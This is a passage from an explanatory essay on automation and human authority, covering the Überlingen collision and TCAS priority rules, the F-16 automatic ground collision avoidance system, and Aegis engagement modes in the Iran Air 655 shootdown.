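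Technicians were also reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night, which had put the radar into a fallback mode. It still showed the aircraft but no longer matched them automatically to their flight plans, and the visual conflict alert was off. That alert normally appears 120 seconds before two aircraft come within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. These two were closing at about 710 knots, so they came within that distance about 33 seconds before the collision. The alert would have appeared at roughly 21:33, leaving the controller nearly 50 seconds to give the order in time.

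An audible alert was still working and sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. Later checks found no fault with the alert. Even if someone had heard it, it would have been too late to preserve the required separation.

The Zurich controller also lost time because of telephone problems. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, with his agreement, and the backup had a fault. He tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers at Karlsruhe, the neighbouring German centre, received a conflict alert on their screens at 21:33:24 and began calling Zurich 12 seconds later. They tried eleven times without getting through. If their first call had connected at once, it would have reached him 13 seconds before the deadline for a normal descent. Karlsruhe could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required its controllers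 to coordinate with Zurich first, and the BFU thought a broadcast would probably have caused confusion without preventing the collision.

The main telephones were working again by 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller, and he did not answer the calls that followed. He was dealing with the Tupolev, and when he saw it start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and returned to the Airbus. The Airbus's crew called him just as the Boeing's crew reported their descent.

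The controller could not see the TCAS advisories, and his radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, close enough to its assigned altitude to look normal. The descent became visible only at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. Even a controller watching both aircraft closely would have had almost no time to recognise what was happening and give a useful instruction.

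### What the rules and manuals required

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. In its operating procedures, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid to pilots and left them free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. ICAO did warn against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but it put the warning in an attachment to a mainly technical document on equipment.

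ICAO had also told controllers not to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory. This rule did not cover the time before the report, when the controller at Überlingen gave all his instructions.

The manufacturer's guide for pilots had a similar problem. It described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could easily suggest that the controller takes priority. But it also required pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicted with a controller's clearance, except in an emergency. The Tupolev's flight manual described TCAS as an additional instrument, and correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. It listed the response to "Climb, climb" as a recommendation, but also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory.

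The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a later account of the accident, concludes that both crews were following procedures as their airlines had taught them. This is fair about the priority their training gave to controllers, but slightly oversimplified. The Tupolev's crew also broke an explicit prohibition in their own manual, which they could not have obeyed while also obeying the controller.

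In 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, advised pilots who received conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS to follow TCAS. But the guidance was for its member states, which included neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered.

The BFU concluded that TCAS can work only if crews follow its advisory without delay and then tell the controller. An advisory appears only when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are failing, so checking it with the controller first uses up the time needed to avoid a collision. The TCAS units on the two aircraft also coordinate their advisories to send the aircraft in opposite directions, which is useful only if crews everywhere rely on it. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that they have "no better basis" for making it than TCAS can provide.

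A pilot may occasionally have good reason to refuse a TCAS advisory, because TCAS can miss other aircraft and terrain. This supports an exception when the pilot has identified a danger, but not when a controller has merely given a conflicting instruction, particularly if the controller does not know about the advisory.

### The published dissents

Russia, Switzerland and Bahrain each asked the BFU to publish objections to its conclusions. All three had a stake in the investigation's outcome because Russia had registered the Tupolev, a Swiss company employed the controller, and Bahrain had registered the Boeing.

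Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew were unable to follow the advisory to climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above them at 36,000. Climbing would have seemed to take them straight into it. This is a good explanation of why they did not climb late in the descent, but it works less well for the first seconds after the advisory. The Tupolev was still at about 36,000 feet when "Climb, climb" first sounded, and the controller gave the misleading position 17 seconds later.

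The Boeing's crew had heard the controller's instructions and the Tupolev's reply, so Russia also thought they could have avoided the collision. But if the Boeing's captain had abandoned his descent in response, and the Tupolev's crew had then decided to obey TCAS after all, both aircraft would have been climbing.

Switzerland wanted the BFU to name a third immediate cause, which was that the Tupolev had descended below 35,000 feet, the altitude the controller had cleared it to. It passed through that altitude at about 1,900 feet a minute and collided 110 feet lower, about three and a half seconds later at that speed. Levelling off exactly at 35,000 feet might therefore have produced a very near miss. The BFU had noted that the commander began to level off too late, and too slowly, to stop at 35,000 feet, but it did not count this as a separate cause. That seems reasonable, since 110 feet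 is not a safe margin and a miss would have been luck.

Bahrain objected that the conclusions put too much weight on individuals and too little on the conditions they worked in. It asked why managers who knew about the night's technical work had not assessed the risks, briefed the staff properly or kept two controllers on duty. This is the most convincing of the three dissents. Zurich's written requirements for letting a controller work alone included working radar and communications and an operational visual conflict alert, and the centre did not meet them on the night of the collision. Bahrain also wanted the conclusions to cover how the Tupolev's crew had worked together before the traffic advisory, when they could see a conflict developing but did not agree on a plan.

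Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for EUROCONTROL, supports much of Bahrain's argument about management. Johnson found that the BFU had offered little guidance on assessing risks before a technical upgrade of this kind. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to the accident. The BFU described a loss of separation in May 2001 that involved the same controller, who was also working a sector alone on that occasion.

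### Japan in 2001 and the change of rule

Nearly the same thing had happened over Japan 17 months before Überlingen. On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller confused the flight numbers of two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, and told the 747 to descend when he meant the DC-10. TCAS then issued a climb advisory to the 747 and a descend advisory to the DC-10. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They missed each other by about 135 metres after the 747's captain saw the DC-10 and dived beneath it. About 100 people on the 747 were injured.

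In the 2001 near miss over Japan, it was daylight and the captain could see the other aircraft in time. At Überlingen, neither crew could judge the other's path until the last few seconds. The Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO state explicitly that TCAS takes priority over controllers' instructions, but their report came out in July 2002, days after the Überlingen collision. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October.

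ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and they must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO kept the sentence about the pilot's best judgement, but a crew in the Tupolev's position would no longer have to decide whether to follow the controller or TCAS.

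A crew may still forget a rule under pressure. In June 2011, over Fribourg in Switzerland, a small Hahn Air business jet received a TCAS advisory to climb, and a Germanwings Airbus A319 received one to descend. The jet's crew began to climb but descended when a controller told them to. The aircraft passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart, with at most 100 feet between them vertically. Both of the jet's pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow TCAS. The investigators could not explain why they had not.

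The jet's crew in the other incident had neither the contradictory manuals nor the near-total lack of practice that the Tupolev's crew had. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that clear rules do not fully solve the problem. Controllers address crews by name, crews obey them on every flight, and in both incidents the controller spoke while the crew was already busy.

### Whether controllers see the advisories

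The 2003 rule governs how pilots respond to contradictory instructions, but a controller who does not know about an advisory can still issue an order that contradicts it. In 2004 the BFU therefore recommended a *downlink*, which would automatically send each advisory from the aircraft to the controller's screen. EUROCONTROL was already working on one, but FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the agency still had work to do to prove the technology.

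At Überlingen, a downlink of the advisory could have helped only if it was very fast. If the advisory had travelled with the ordinary radar data, it could have appeared on the controller's screen at the next update, at about 21:35:00, four seconds after it was issued and three seconds before he repeated his order. He might then have stayed silent, which would have given the Tupolev's crew longer to finish their discussion. If processing had delayed the advisory until the following update, at 21:35:12, he would already have spoken. The BFU also recommended that radar covering cruising aircraft update at least every eight seconds.

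A faster display would leave a difficult question about responsibility. Under ICAO's procedures, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its clearance to follow an advisory. But an advisory on the screen shows only what TCAS has instructed, which the crew may not be following. A controller who sees a climb advisory for a descending aircraft might want to intervene, and could easily make things worse.

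Some control centres now show advisories to their controllers, but ICAO does not require it, and controllers at many other centres still depend on the pilot's radio call.

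## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets

A fighter pilot diving towards the ground may be unconscious and unable to follow any instruction, unlike the crews at Überlingen, who were awake and had a few seconds to choose between two. The US Air Force has therefore given its F-16s the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls just before the aircraft would hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. It acts without the pilot's approval and leaves the pilot almost no time to veto it.

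Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground, which the military calls controlled flight into terrain. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine.

### Why spoken warnings failed

Pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground for several reasons, including loss of consciousness. In a hard turn, acceleration drains blood from the brain, and the pilot can pass out within seconds. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds. Jaros (2016), a retired F-16 pilot, writes in *In the Seat With AGCAS* that a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds.

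Other pilots are conscious but have lost track of the ground. Matthew LaCourse, a contract pilot, became disoriented during an intercept mission in November 2014 and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. Pilots can also concentrate so hard on a target that they forget their altitude. One night in June 2009, Captain George Houghton, wearing night-vision goggles, dived steeply at a ground target at more than 450 knots. Jaros, who had flown from the same base that evening, describes the attack as textbook except that Houghton did not pull up in time.

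The Air Force had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had carried six different warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a spoken warning, and a pilot absorbed in a target may not notice one. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that more training did not help either, and that neither a pilot's total experience nor the amount of recent flying affected the crash rate.

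The warnings also annoyed pilots who were in no danger. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and pull up. A pilot flying a low attack correctly has often not started to pull up by then, so the warning sounds anyway. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings, and some switched them off. An automatic recovery doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can begin later, when a pilot in control would already have acted.

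### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation show where the aircraft is on that map. The first version of Auto GCAS, in the mid-1980s, instead used a radar altimeter, which measured only the height above the ground directly below and so could not detect a hill ahead.

The computer then selects the relevant part of the map. In straight flight this is a fan-shaped area in front of the aircraft, and in a turn the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive it is an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction. The computer divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to make a simple side-on profile of the ground.

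Meanwhile, the computer keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that instant. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. If any part of the predicted path touches the ground profile, the computer starts the recovery.

The aircraft can therefore point straight at the ground without triggering the system, as long as a recovery begun at that moment would still clear the ground. A designer can add a buffer for errors in the map or the prediction by treating the ground as higher than it is. Altunkaya and Ozkol use a buffer of 100 metres in their simulations.

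Earlier systems worked from altitude, and a short calculation shows why that was a poor trigger. If an aircraft already has its wings level and keeps a steady speed V, the height it loses in pulling out of a dive at angle γ is

height lost = (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the strength of the pull-up, which is 5 for Auto GCAS.

| Dive angle | Height lost at 450 knots (feet) | Height lost at 600 knots (feet) |
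|---|---|---|
| 10° | 68 | 121 |
| 30° | 591 | 1,050 |
| 60° | 2,112 | 3,754 |

A system that always pulled up at 2,500 feet would save the aircraft in a 60-degree dive at 450 knots but not at 600. It would also interrupt every shallow attack that went below 2,500 feet, although the pilot might need less than 100 feet to recover. The real calculation must also include the roll, which uses more height if the aircraft is upside down.

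Just before the recovery starts, converging chevrons appear on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft and pulls up until it is clear of the terrain, and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel a recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick (pilots call this "paddling off"), and can also disable the system.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

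Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues explain that the system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, written for the Air Force, explains that "do no harm" means Auto GCAS must not send the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. An error about which way is up could cause the computer to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16's flight controls have several redundant channels, but some of the equipment that supplies data to Auto GCAS does not. Monitoring software therefore checks whether the data can be trusted before allowing a recovery.

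"Do not interfere" covers low flying, ground attack, air combat and close formation, all of which bring a fighter close to things it could hit. The argument for ranking this above saving the aircraft is that pilots will switch off a system that keeps getting in their way. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source design for small aircraft, makes this argument and adds that repeated needless recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot.

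Suppose a cautious system would prevent every crash if left on, but it activates needlessly so often that pilots disable it on a fifth of their flights. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, it prevents 80% of them. A less cautious system misses 2% of crashes but never activates needlessly, so pilots always leave it on and it prevents 98%.

A recovery that is too gentle can also be a nuisance activation. Altunkaya and Ozkol report a consensus that a recovery should be "timely and aggressive", meaning that the aircraft should pull up as hard as the limits allow and come right down to the edge of the buffer. A gentler pull-up would have to start earlier, when the pilot could still have recovered with a harder one, so the pilot would reasonably regard it as unnecessary.

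### The last second and a half

To find out when the system should act, the laboratory had test pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns told Air Force Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. Her team set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of "available reaction time" left.

The 1.5 seconds makes sense only as time before the last moment at which a recovery would still work, which is also how the magazine appears to use its other figure. The magazine describes the 1.5 seconds as time before impact, but that cannot be right for steep dives. At 450 knots in a 60-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 660 feet a second, so 1.5 seconds before impact it is less than 1,000 feet up and needs over 2,000 feet to recover.

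On that reading, competent pilots pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare, while Auto GCAS acts with at most 0.8 seconds left. No competent pilot would deliberately still be diving during the gap of at least 0.7 seconds between the two. This gap allows Auto GCAS to avoid most nuisance activations while still saving the aircraft.

Auto GCAS is a last-resort design, because a surprised pilot would find it very hard to notice the danger, decide what to do and pull back in 0.8 seconds. TCAS gives pilots at least three times as long to respond.

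When the system takes over, the pilot is too late to recover only because people take time to react. In the same 60-degree dive, a 7-g pull-up would take about 1,440 feet, nearly 700 less than the automatic one. A pilot who reacted instantly and pulled that hard could start about a second later than the system and still survive. The system therefore lets a conscious pilot add to its pull. The first pilot it saved, who was diving steeply to strafe a target in November 2014, pulled 7 g during the recovery. Air Force Magazine gives the lowest point of that dive as just over 500 feet in one place and 1,680 in another, so it is hard to say how much height his pull saved.

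A veto has little value at this point to a pilot who is really about to crash, since using it would be fatal. The paddle switch is for needless recoveries, when a pilot who knows where the ground is wants to get back to what they were doing. Pilots mainly exercise control earlier, since Auto GCAS does nothing for the whole flight up to that last second and a half.

### A student unconscious at 17,000 feet

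In May 2016 a student from an Arizona Air National Guard training squadron was practising air combat against his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan. The student made a turn of more than 8 g with the afterburner on and lost consciousness at 17,000 feet. His F-16 rolled into a dive and was soon approaching the speed of sound.

O'Sullivan radioed "Two recover" as the student passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. About two seconds later, with the student at 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive, he called again. Just under two seconds later, he was making a third call when Auto GCAS took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. O'Sullivan could see exactly what was wrong, but his three warnings in about four seconds did no good because the student could not hear them.

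The aircraft rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g. It levelled out below 4,400 feet, so the recovery used over 4,300 feet. The formula above gives about 3,800 feet for a 55-degree dive at that speed, and the time it took to roll upright probably explains much of the difference. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

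The episode lasted less than 30 seconds. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the system had acted or the student had woken up in time. They worked it out afterwards from the head-up display recording.

A restricted-time veto would also have saved this student, because an unconscious pilot cannot press a cancel button. But the countdown would have had to start earlier to give pilots time to object, so conscious pilots would have had to keep cancelling it during ordinary attacks.

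### Saves, false activations and crashes

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, the head of the company's Israeli branch also put the number at "at least" 13 pilots. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an older count. Both counts already exceed the ten lives that the Air Force expected in 2016 the system would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

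Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt of that when the pilot was unconscious in a 55-degree dive. It is harder to be sure when the pilot was awake and pulling up, as in the first save, because a few of those pilots might have escaped without help.

The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. In the tests that finished in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Griffin and colleagues say the flight tests showed that it would have prevented every past F-16 crash of this type in which the landing gear was up.

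That qualification excludes many approaches and landings, when an aircraft is supposed to get close to the ground. Captain William Dubois died in December 2014 after losing his bearings on a landing approach. A pilot whom Auto GCAS had saved wrote that it might have prevented both this crash and LaCourse's. The pilot may be right about LaCourse, but if Dubois had his landing gear down, the claim by Griffin and colleagues does not cover his crash.

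The best-documented crashes that Auto GCAS did not prevent involved aircraft that did not have it. One killed test pilot Major Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer in 2001. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the commander of George's old squadron later said that an automatic recovery could have saved them. Engineers had already demonstrated Auto GCAS on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive until the Air Force upgraded the fleet for other reasons between 2000 and 2005. Jaros names seven F-16 pilots killed between 1998 and 2013 who he thinks could have been saved by such a system.

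The Air Force was also slow to recognise how large the problem was. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind an earlier decision to halt the programme and found that it used raw accident counts instead of rates per hour flown. From the rates, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly or could not react at all. He calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in aircraft.

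The VAIL project claims that F-16s have had no crashes of this kind since the system was installed. Only the accident reports could confirm that, and the project has an obvious reason to be enthusiastic because it builds similar systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* is more careful, quoting one of the laboratory's fighter experts as saying that Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" the problem for one group of newer F-16s. Because preventing collisions is the third priority in the system's design, even these aircraft can still hit the ground if the pilot has disabled the system or if unreliable data have made it inactive.

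There is less evidence on nuisance activations. A pilot from a test squadron told Jaros that its members had experienced three in 1,000 flying hours. Early users complained about recoveries during strafing. The same pilot said the system is likely to activate if the attack is slow and shallow, or very fast and steep, but not if it is flown at the recommended speed and angle. Air Force Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* mentions that testers were still working on fixes for problems found in service.

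If 600 equipped F-16s each flew 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues use in their cost estimates for older F-16s, they would fly 180,000 hours in total. At the test squadron's rate of three needless recoveries per 1,000 hours, they would have 540 a year, against roughly one save. Test pilots probably trigger the system more often than most pilots, so the true number may be much lower. But even at a tenth of that rate, there would be about 50 needless recoveries for every save.

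Pilots seem to accept this. Jaros interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. He probably wasn't looking for critics, since he dedicated his article to pilots killed in such crashes, and some of the people he interviewed had lost friends. Still, his interviewees discussed the needless recoveries openly, and the one who described them in the most detail was also among the system's strongest supporters.

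### Versions for other aircraft

Auto GCAS entered service on the F-35 in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force had originally planned. Lockheed Martin says the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s, and the F-35 programme office estimates that it will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

The F-22 has a simpler version that starts the automatic recovery at a preset altitude and does not scan the terrain. This version has the weakness shown in the table above, but EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that it has saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

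Older F-16s were harder to equip because their analogue flight computers had no software to update. Griffin and colleagues counted about 1,400 of these jets, some 1,000 of them in foreign air forces. Their solution adds digital processor cards to the computer's spare slots. The cards can send commands as if they came from the pilot's stick and pedals. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system in April 2026.

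Small civilian aircraft and transports cannot use the fighters' recovery because they lack the power to climb steeply away from rising ground, but they fly more slowly and can turn in less space. The VAIL project's design therefore calculates at least three escape paths (a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn) and must choose among them as well as decide when to act.

Altunkaya and Ozkol, who work at Istanbul Technical University, have proposed a method that avoids the repeated prediction of recovery paths, which takes a lot of computing. They tested it on a simulated F-16, but the mathematics is not specific to that aircraft. Let b be the aircraft's height above the safety buffer, v the rate at which that height is changing (negative in a descent), and a its vertical acceleration. The computer requires that

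a + k₂v + k₁b ≥ 0

High above the ground, k₁b is large, so the pilot can do almost anything without breaking the rule. As the aircraft descends, b shrinks. If v is also strongly negative, the sum can stay above zero only if the aircraft accelerates upwards. The computer then changes the pilot's pitch command by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule.

The constants k₁ and k₂ determine how late and how sharply the aircraft pulls up. Altunkaya and Ozkol set k₁ equal to k₂² ÷ 4 so that the aircraft descends to the buffer without oscillating or reacting sluggishly. They adjust the values for speed, pitch and bank angle. Separate limits stop the computer from stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

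The simulated aircraft recovered from 499 of 500 random dives. The result is promising, but nobody has flown the system, its constants were tuned over flat ground, and the published scenarios use a basic rectangular terrain scan. In service, most of the difficulty may come from poor maps and faulty sensors, which the F-16 system's 1,670 test recoveries at least partly covered.

### Why the ground is an easy case

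Auto GCAS is good evidence that a machine can safely take control without human approval in the right conditions. But it operates in unusually favourable conditions, so it does not show that full automation is safe in general.

The automation controls the aircraft for only a few seconds. For the rest of the flight the pilot decides where to go, how low to fly and what to attack, so the automation's decisions have little chance to build on one another. Everyone also shares the goal of not hitting the ground, so the computer can work from the aircraft's position and motion and the shape of the land, which does not move, without having to infer anyone's intentions.

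A needless recovery also usually does little harm. It may spoil an attack or a training exercise, but the pilot can cancel the recovery and try again, so the Air Force can tolerate many needless recoveries for each save. If every needless recovery destroyed something, even a rate far below three in 1,000 hours would be unacceptable.

Some needless recoveries could be dangerous, though. A sudden pull-up in close formation might cause a mid-air collision, according to Air Force Magazine, and one pilot Jaros interviewed mentions unnecessary recoveries during formation flight. In combat, an aircraft that climbs abruptly out of a low attack could also become easier to shoot at.

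The Air Force has also tried to prevent mid-air collisions automatically, which is harder because the other aircraft, unlike the ground, is moving. These collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses. A single pull-up is not enough to avoid another fighter, so the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System chooses from nine manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down and holding the controls still until the danger has passed. The two aircraft's computers have to coordinate their manoeuvres and ensure that avoiding each other does not send either aircraft into the ground.

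The laboratory demonstrated a combined ground and air collision avoidance system in flight in 2017. Several years later it was still not in service, because the Air Force did not have the fast, encrypted data link that the aircraft needed to keep exchanging their positions and intended manoeuvres.

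## Aegis engagement modes and the shootdown of Iran Air 655

A warship's crew, unlike an F-16's ground-avoidance computer, may have to judge the intentions of an unknown aircraft, sometimes within minutes. On 3 July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all of the roughly 290 people aboard.

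The Aegis weapon system aboard the Vincennes can fire without waiting for approval, but it launched the missiles at Iran Air 655 only because the crew ordered it to. It had also tracked the airliner correctly. The shootdown is therefore a poor example of an automated weapon's mistake, though people sometimes cite it as one.

### Rules written in advance

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles into one air-defense system. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, a fact file updated in 2021, describes a radar that can track more than 100 targets while it searches for others and guides missiles. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, calls Aegis the Navy's first system that can react fully automatically to an intense air attack.

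How much Aegis does automatically depends on its *doctrine statements*, which are rules written in advance for handling any track that meets set conditions. A track is the system's record of one detected object. According to Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, the conditions can include the track's position, altitude, course and speed, and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The crew writes the statements before a deployment to suit the threats it expects, and should update them when the ship moves to another region.

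The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, lists some of the rules active on Vincennes. One labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another sent IFF queries to tracks every minute. The airliner never flew above 13,500 feet or much faster than 380 knots, so it did not come close to meeting the "assumed enemy" rule.

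With doctrine statements, people can make some decisions before they are in a hurry. But they have to foresee the situation and understand how the rules will combine. Montgomery, a Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and found that they did not fully trust the system to engage without approval. One reason was that they did not understand how the statements interact. Another was that radar can miss real objects or detect ones that are not there, especially near a coast.

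### Who has to act in each mode

Scharre, in *Army of None*, describes four modes, which differ in how much of an engagement the crew leaves to the system.

| Mode | What Aegis does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Carries out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out how to hit the target | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Completes more of the steps before launch | Takes a final action to fire |
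| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet the doctrine statements | Steps in only to stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM is management by consent, because the ship does not fire until someone acts. Only Auto-Special is management by exception, and its veto window may be very short if the track is a fast missile.

Aegis also has a physical safeguard, a key-operated fire inhibit switch. When the switch is off, the ship's vertical launchers cannot fire, whatever the doctrine statements require. Montgomery reports that the Navy deliberately keeps a human step before engagement, both through this switch and through the way crews write their doctrine statements.

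A system can therefore be on "auto" in one respect and still be unable to fire. *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide, describes a state in which the firing devices are installed and the system may be set to engage automatically, but an operator must move it into a more tactical mode before it can fire.

Auto-Special exists because some threats arrive too fast for a crew to approve firing. Montgomery imagines a destroyer whose crew sounds the alarm less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit the ship. Whether crews should still have to approve self-defence in such cases is a policy question. The Army's Patriot system has similar origins and also has an automatic mode, but its crews used it differently. An airliner approaches much more slowly than such missiles, and Vincennes had Flight 655 on radar for about seven minutes.

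The names of the modes and who must act in each are public, but the doctrine statements that ships now carry are not, and the radar's error rate is classified. The published 1988 investigation has the upper limits of the "assumed enemy" rule and one entire item on the ship's combat doctrine blacked out. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often a ship in Auto-Special would fire at the wrong aircraft.

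### The surface battle

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. The United States had been escorting tankers there since 1987. In the days before the shootdown, commanders warned their ships to expect Iranian attacks around the Fourth of July. They also reported that Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

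On the morning of 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw 13 small Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. One group of boats later fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The cruiser and the frigate closed in at high speed, and two of the boats turned towards them. At 06:43 UTC, with permission from their commanders, both warships opened fire.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, bound for Dubai and 27 minutes behind schedule. The control tower did not warn the pilots about the battle.

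The fighting continued throughout the flight. At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the cruiser's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the officers were directing the battle. Captain Will Rogers thought the boats were the most immediate danger and kept his own display on them.

### The airliner's seven minutes

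The ranges and altitudes below come mainly from the cruiser's own data tapes, which Navy analysts examined after the shootdown.

| Time (UTC) | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Aegis detects the airliner |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | Vincennes broadcasts its first warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The crew identifies the aircraft as an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Vincennes tells its commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
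| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | USS Sides, another frigate, gives the last warning on the international distress frequency |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Rogers had much less than seven minutes to decide. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had known about the aircraft as a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the time at less than five minutes. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the real decision took less than one minute, because Rogers was busy with the boats until the aircraft was nearly 10 miles away.

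These estimates are compatible because they are measured from different starting points. Aegis had seven minutes of data on the aircraft, but about half that time passed before anyone drew the captain's attention to it, and he then spent most of the remaining time on something else.

The deadline came from the weapons Rogers feared. Iranian aircraft could launch Maverick missiles from up to 13 miles away, and his own defences became less likely to work against an aircraft within 10 miles. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had not detected radar signals from the aircraft. At 380 knots it takes about 95 seconds to fly from 20 miles to 10, and Rogers used nearly all of that time.

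### How the airliner became an F-14

Commanders had given ships a standing order to identify every track that started in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so an operator on Vincennes first gave the airliner that label. Crist later ordered a correction to this guidance.

The F-14 label came from a mistaken IFF reading. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but normally only military aircraft reply in Mode II. At about 06:50 the operator responsible for identifying aircraft saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14.

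The reply almost certainly came from another aircraft. When the airliner took off, the operator had set his equipment to listen for replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the airliner, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so his equipment may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis, which matched IFF replies to individual tracks, recorded only Mode III from the airliner, with the code 6760.

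Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen the senior officers were watching. Several people also thought they had heard an F-14 report from the ship's intelligence team, which denied making one. The label and the supposed report could now make a single misread reply seem corroborated.

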